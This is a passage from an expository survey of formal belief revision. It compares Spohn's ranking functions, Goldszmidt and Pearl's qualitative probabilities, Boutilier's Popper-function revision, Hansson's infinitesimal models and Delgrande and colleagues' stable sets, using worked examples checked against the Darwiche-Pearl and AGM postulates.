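The p-worlds all shift by the same amount so that the best of them has rank 0, and the ¬p-worlds all shift by the same amount so that the best of them has rank n. The distances within each group stay the same, so DP1 and DP2 hold. DP3 and DP4 also hold as long as n is not lower than the firmness with which she already believed p. The result is another ranking function, so she can apply the rule again.

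| World | Rank before | After learning m with firmness 1 | After learning m with firmness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the magazine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If Philippa now learns that m was false, "only the book" returns to rank 0 and she believes it, as DP2 requires. If she learns instead that "only the magazine" is false, what she then believes depends on how firmly she had accepted m. At firmness 1 she leaves open "only the book" and "both", and at firmness 2 she believes "both".

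Firmness also helps with the thousand claims, provided that they arrive separately. Suppose someone has no opinion about the room, so every world has rank 0. If she learns from a single message that both items are on the floor, and later learns that the magazine is not, she has no opinion about the book. If she instead accepts the two claims one after the other, each with firmness 1, "only the book" has rank 1 and "neither" has rank 2. When she then learns that the magazine is not on the floor, she still believes that the book is. DP2 holds in both cases, so the result depends on how we divide the news into inputs.

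The theory's resemblance to probability is close. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, a 1992 paper later posted online, treat a rank as an order of magnitude. They write each probability in terms of a tiny number ε and take the rank to be the exponent of the largest term, so that a world with probability near ε² has rank 2. Adding probabilities then amounts to taking the lowest rank, because ε + ε² is about as large as ε. Multiplying them amounts to adding ranks. Jeffrey's rule becomes

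κ′(q) = min[κ(q | p) + κ′(p), κ(q | ¬p) + κ′(¬p)]

which is Spohn's rule when κ′(p) is 0 and κ′(¬p) is n.

Goldszmidt and Pearl apply this to a party. They start with the rule that if Mary goes, Bill will stay at home. This rule gives rank 5 to the case where both go and rank 0 to every other case. Mary turns out to be very well dressed, so the hosts come to believe with firmness 3 that she is going, and hence that Bill is not. Then someone reports a strong hunch that Bill will go.

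| Who comes | At first | After seeing Mary's clothes | Hunch counted as separate evidence | Hunch taken as the final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Only Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Bill | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the informant knows nothing about Mary's clothes, the hosts should count the hunch as separate evidence and shift the balance between "Bill comes" and "Bill stays at home" by 3, which leaves them with no opinion about whether Bill or Mary will come. If the informant has already taken everything into account, the hosts should set their belief that Bill is coming to firmness 3, which leads them to conclude that Mary will stay away. Separate evidence has the same effect in any order, like the multiplied odds in Baltag and Smets's event models. The order of final verdicts generally matters, because a later one can override an earlier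 one on a related matter.

Spohn's revisions satisfy the AGM postulates. Goldszmidt and Pearl make his method more practical by computing the ranks from a short list of if-then rules, since nobody could rank every world by hand. They also acknowledge a limitation, which is that small probabilities never add up to a serious doubt, however many there are, unlike in the lottery paradox.

### Revising a whole Popper function

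Ranks give Philippa beliefs but no degrees of confidence among the worlds she leaves open. Boutilier (1995), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Belief States*, adds these degrees by giving each world a weight as well as a rank. His earlier model of classical revision followed by weighting did this too, but here the ranks are numbers, so Spohn's rule can change them. Each revision therefore produces a complete new Popper function, which the agent can revise in turn.

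The ratios between weights in different layers never affect a single revision, but they can affect a second one. Suppose that weights stay fixed while ranks change, and that Philippa's background weights are 0.35 for "only the book" and 0.375 for "both". After she accepts m with firmness 1, the two worlds share rank 1. If she then learns that it isn't only the magazine, she gives them probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.52 respectively. If the weight for "both" had been 0.1, she would have started with exactly the same Popper function, because "both" was alone at its rank, but after the same two revisions she would give "both" a probability of only about 0.22.

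The distances between ranks also matter. If "both" had started at rank 3 and "neither" at rank 5, the initial Popper function would again have been the same, but after the same two pieces of news she would have believed "only the book". A review of Boutilier's paper under the same title, *On the revision of probabilistic belief states* (1996), reports that he acknowledged that this model's main disadvantage is that it needs more information than other models.

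Boutilier's other method avoids the added ranks and derives the revised function from the structure already in the original Popper function. Both methods depart from the approach that assigns one Popper function to each ordinary probability function. On that approach, two agents with the same current probabilities must respond in the same way to every surprise, even if one of them has just given up a belief that the other never had. Boutilier also considers treating a Popper function as shorthand for an ordinary probability function of a certain type, and shows that neither method has a natural interpretation as conditioning on such a function. A probabilistic account of repeated revision therefore needs something besides conditioning.

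### Infinitesimal doubts

*A Characterization of Probability-based Dichotomous Belief Revision* (Hansson 2022) describes an agent who believes whatever has probability 1 or infinitesimally less, so she can hold a full belief and later give it up. In one example, she is as sure that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania as that Paris is the capital of France. Then the front page of a newspaper she trusts names another city as the capital. She had given this headline an infinitesimal probability, but she had given a far smaller one to the headline appearing while Dar es Salaam was the capital. When she conditions on the headline, she therefore gives up her belief.

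Conditioning, however, would make her permanently certain of the headline and of every later piece of news. Hansson (2023), in *Iterated AGM Revision Based on Probability Revision*, therefore uses Jeffrey's rule to raise the probability of the news to 1 − δ, where δ is infinitesimal. A sentence whose probability starts strictly between 0 and 1 then never reaches 0 or 1.

Suppose Philippa gives probability almost exactly 0.7 to "only the book" and 0.3 to "only the magazine", ε to "both" and ε² to "neither". She learns m with δ = ε. "Only the magazine" rises to within an infinitesimal of 1, "only the book" falls to about ε, and "both" rises to about 3.3ε. If she then learns that it isn't only the magazine, she gives "both" about 0.77 and "only the book" about 0.23. If δ had been ε² in the first step, she would have ended up believing "both".

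These results match the ranks in the table, and Hansson proves that they always do in a finite language. A world with a probability of the order of εⁿ has rank n, and a δ of that order places the best ¬p-worlds at rank n. To get whole-number ranks, Hansson allows only probabilities that are fractions built from real numbers and whole powers of one infinitesimal, which excludes values such as the square root of ε. As in his result for a single revision, the agent's beliefs change by AGM revision at each step unless the news is contradictory.

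Hansson also gives a proof of all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates, using the correspondence with ranks. The p-worlds keep their ranks relative to one another, and so do the ¬p-worlds, which gives DP1 and DP2. For DP3 and DP4, the proof relies on ¬p-worlds becoming less probable relative to p-worlds. This can fail if the agent already believed p more firmly than the new δ allows. Suppose p is true at x and y and false at z, and that x has probability almost 1, y has ε³ and z has ε⁵. On learning "y or z", the agent would believe y, and so p. If she first learns p with δ = ε, the probability of z rises from ε⁵ to ε, above that of y. On learning "y or z", she now believes z and rejects p, which violates DP3. Hansson's result therefore needs the condition that learning a sentence never makes the agent less sure of it. Flaminio and colleagues found the same problem in the model of Delgrande and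 colleagues.

Hansson's 2022 model instead concerns how likely an event was, given the evidence. It separates hidden states of the world, such as whether a coin is fair, from observable events, such as its landing heads. An observation moves probability between the states, but the probability of each event in a given state stays the same. Suppose that a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads. The probability that it is two-headed rises to 2/3, and the probability of heads rises from 3/4 to 5/6. The agent does not come to believe "heads", so Success fails. This is reasonable, because the 5/6 measures how likely the coin was to land heads, and nobody doubts that it did.

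According to Hansson, the other AGM postulates, except for Inclusion, hold in slightly modified form. However, the ordinary version of Inclusion seems to hold here. If the agent comes to believe q on learning p, q must be nearly certain in every state that had a real chance of producing p, so she must already have believed "if p then q". Hansson's exception presumably concerns a different version of the postulate.

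### Repeated revision with ordinary probabilities

The stable-set model of Delgrande and colleagues needs no infinitesimals. Its agent revises by Jeffrey's rule and never becomes certain of new information, so no world's probability drops to 0, and a world the agent has ruled out can always return. But the Darwiche-Pearl postulates no longer hold in full.

The counterexample extends the earlier case of worlds A, B, C and D, where p is true at all but C. Four remote worlds now share a total probability of 0.001, and A to D share the rest in their old proportions. The agent raises the probability of p from 0.75 to 0.9, and this change agrees with AGM revision.

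| Remote world | p | Before, in thousandths | After, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | true | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| F | false | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| G | true | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| H | true | 0.10 | 0.12 |

At first E, F and G tie, because E does not outweigh the other three worlds together and F does not outweigh G and H together, but G outweighs H. After the agent learns p, E has probability 0.54 against 0.46 for the other three together, so it ranks above them by itself. If she learns only "E or G", she leaves both open. If she learns p first and then "E or G", she believes E. This violates DP1, which requires the same beliefs in both cases because "E or G" implies p.

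Jeffrey's rule kept the ratio between E and G at 2.25 to 1 throughout. Their ranks changed because whether a set is stable depends on how the probability of each world in it compares with the total probability of the worlds outside it. That total can include worlds where the news is true and worlds where it is false. Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of these two groups by different factors, so the total changes relative to the probability of E. If the agent ranked worlds only by their probabilities, all four conditions would hold. In Hansson's model, a world's rank depends only on the order of its own probability, so F could not affect whether E and G tie.

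Delgrande and colleagues prove weaker versions of the conditions for DP1, DP2 and DP3, but their theorem doesn't cover DP4. If one world ranks strictly above another, the news may produce a tie between them but cannot reverse their order in the cases that those conditions cover. They suggest that weakening DP2 may be an advantage, given the example of the thousand claims, but it doesn't help much there. Jeffrey's rule preserves the ratios among the worlds where the conjunction is false, and equally probable worlds always share a rank, so someone who began with equal probabilities for all the worlds would still lose the other 999 claims.

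### Whether the levels assume the answer

A sceptic can say that ranks and infinitesimals agree with AGM because their designers built in the qualitative structure from the start. For ranks this is plainly true. In *Ranking Theory*, by Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, the axioms are equivalent to the guarantee that beliefs are consistent and closed under logic, however firm a conviction must be to count as a belief. Infinitesimals give the same guarantee, since a million infinitesimal doubts still add up to an infinitesimal. Ordinary doubts can add up to a large one. If ε is one thousandth, ignoring ten worlds of rank 1 leaves out a probability of about 0.01, which an agent may well accept. With a thousand such worlds the approximation is useless, although the ranks are the same.

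Hansson's own dice example shows how much the assumption matters. A friend throws nine dice and gets nine sixes, which had a probability of about one in ten million if the dice were fair. Hansson thinks you would now suspect that the dice are loaded, and he represents the earlier probability of this as infinitesimal. But an infinitesimal divided by one ten-millionth is still infinitesimal, so in the model you remain fully convinced that the dice are fair, and would remain so after any finite number of further throws. If you had instead given a probability of one in a million to dice that always land on six, conditioning would raise it to about 0.91. The model behaves as Preservation requires, because nine sixes are consistent with fair dice. A defender could reply that nobody should fully believe that a friend's dice are fair, but then full belief is again as rare as it was when Gärdenfors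 required probability 1, even if an agent can now give it up.

Hansson describes the infinitesimals as a modelling device for keeping track of possibilities that an agent currently neglects. This use is sensible and answers the objection that conditioning makes certainties permanent. It doesn't explain why an agent should neglect a possibility, so it doesn't derive beliefs from ordinary degrees of confidence. Kern-Isberner and colleagues do not attempt such a derivation. They hold that the parallel between the two calculations gives no reason to read ranks as probabilities, and develop ranking theory as an independent theory of belief.

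An independent theory of ranks needs an account of where its numbers come from, since "rank 2" has no obvious meaning in terms of bets. In 2008, Matthias Hild and Spohn gave one based on how an agent gives up beliefs one after another without replacing them. If she does so in the way the theory prescribes, her choices determine all her ranks except for the unit of measurement. Kern-Isberner and colleagues note that psychologists have used betting in experiments but have not yet used this procedure.
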